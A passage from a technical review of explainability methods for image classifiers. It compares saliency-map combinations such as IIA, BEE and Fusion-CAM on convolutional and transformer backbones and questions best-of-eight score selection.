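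The best layer doesn't transfer either. On ResNet-101, using the second-to-last layer instead of the last improved IIA2's deletion score from 12.82 to 10.32. On ViT-B, the same change worsened it from 13.12 to 14.76. Barkan and colleagues attribute this difference to resolution. On ResNet-101, the second-to-last layer has a 14×14 grid and the last layer only 7×7, while on ViT-B the grid is the same size in every layer.

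### Later comparisons with IIA

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues found that IIA had the best deletion score on two convolutional networks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it scored 11.41, against 14.59 for Score-CAM, the next best. They didn't publish deletion scores for the two transformers, where the evidence for IIA's lead comes from their new measures. ConEx narrowly beat IIA on three convolutional networks.

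*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that beats IIA on all eight measures, on both ResNet-101 and ViT-B. BEE learns which kinds of baseline tend to work well, draws eight baselines for each image, and makes a map from each. It then keeps the map with the best score on the measure being reported, whereas IIA gets only one map per image.

Choosing the best of eight maps raises the score even if the maps are no better on average. If the eight scores follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The BEE paper also uses the IIA2 scores for IIA. BEE without fine-tuning leads IIA3 on insertion by 2.03 points on ResNet-101 and 0.42 on ViT-B. A standard deviation of 0.3 points among the eight maps' scores would be enough to produce the whole lead on ViT-B. A fairer test would select the map by one measure and score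 it by another, or give IIA eight attempts too.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that trains a second network to draw maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels isn't differentiable, so the method uses a smooth approximation during training. This is less circular than choosing among maps of the test image, because the network has to produce a good map for a new image in one pass. But better deletion or insertion scores would still partly reflect what the network was trained to optimize, so the gain test should use a different measure, such as correctness on FunnyBirds.

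All the comparisons that include IIA share authors with the original paper. Neither LATEC nor the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues includes it, so no independent group has yet confirmed its lead on both kinds of backbone.

### Where the other combinations stand

Most other combinations have scores on only one family of backbones. The table lists backbones with published scores for the maps unless it notes otherwise:

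| Combination | Convolutional networks | Plain vision transformers | Swin or linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-CAM | ResNet-50, VGG16, MobileNet | none | none |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | EfficientNet-B0 and B1 | none | none |
| Averages of seven or twelve maps | ResNet-18 | none | none |
| MetaCAM | DenseNet161 (main example) | none | none |
| ConEx | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Base | concept vectors only | none |
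| AG-CAM | none | ViT-Base | none |
| BiCAM | none | ViT-B/16 | example maps on Swin-B |
| Grad-ECLIP | example maps on CLIP's ResNet-50 | CLIP's ViT-B/16 | none |
| Prompt-CAM | none | DINO | none |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base, CLIP | none |
| IIA | ResNet-101, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-Base | ViT-B, ViT-S | none |

The gains from AG-CAM and ConEx are unknown even on their original backbones, because each method has at least one component with no published score on its own. Dekdegue and colleagues scored each of Fusion-CAM's two components, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, but only on convolutional networks. Both can also run on a transformer's tokens, so the combination could be tested on ViT-B/16 once the tester chooses a layer and a way to pool gradients.

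None of the combinations has published scores on Swin or a linear-attention network. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers, so the component that a combination has to beat may be different on these networks.
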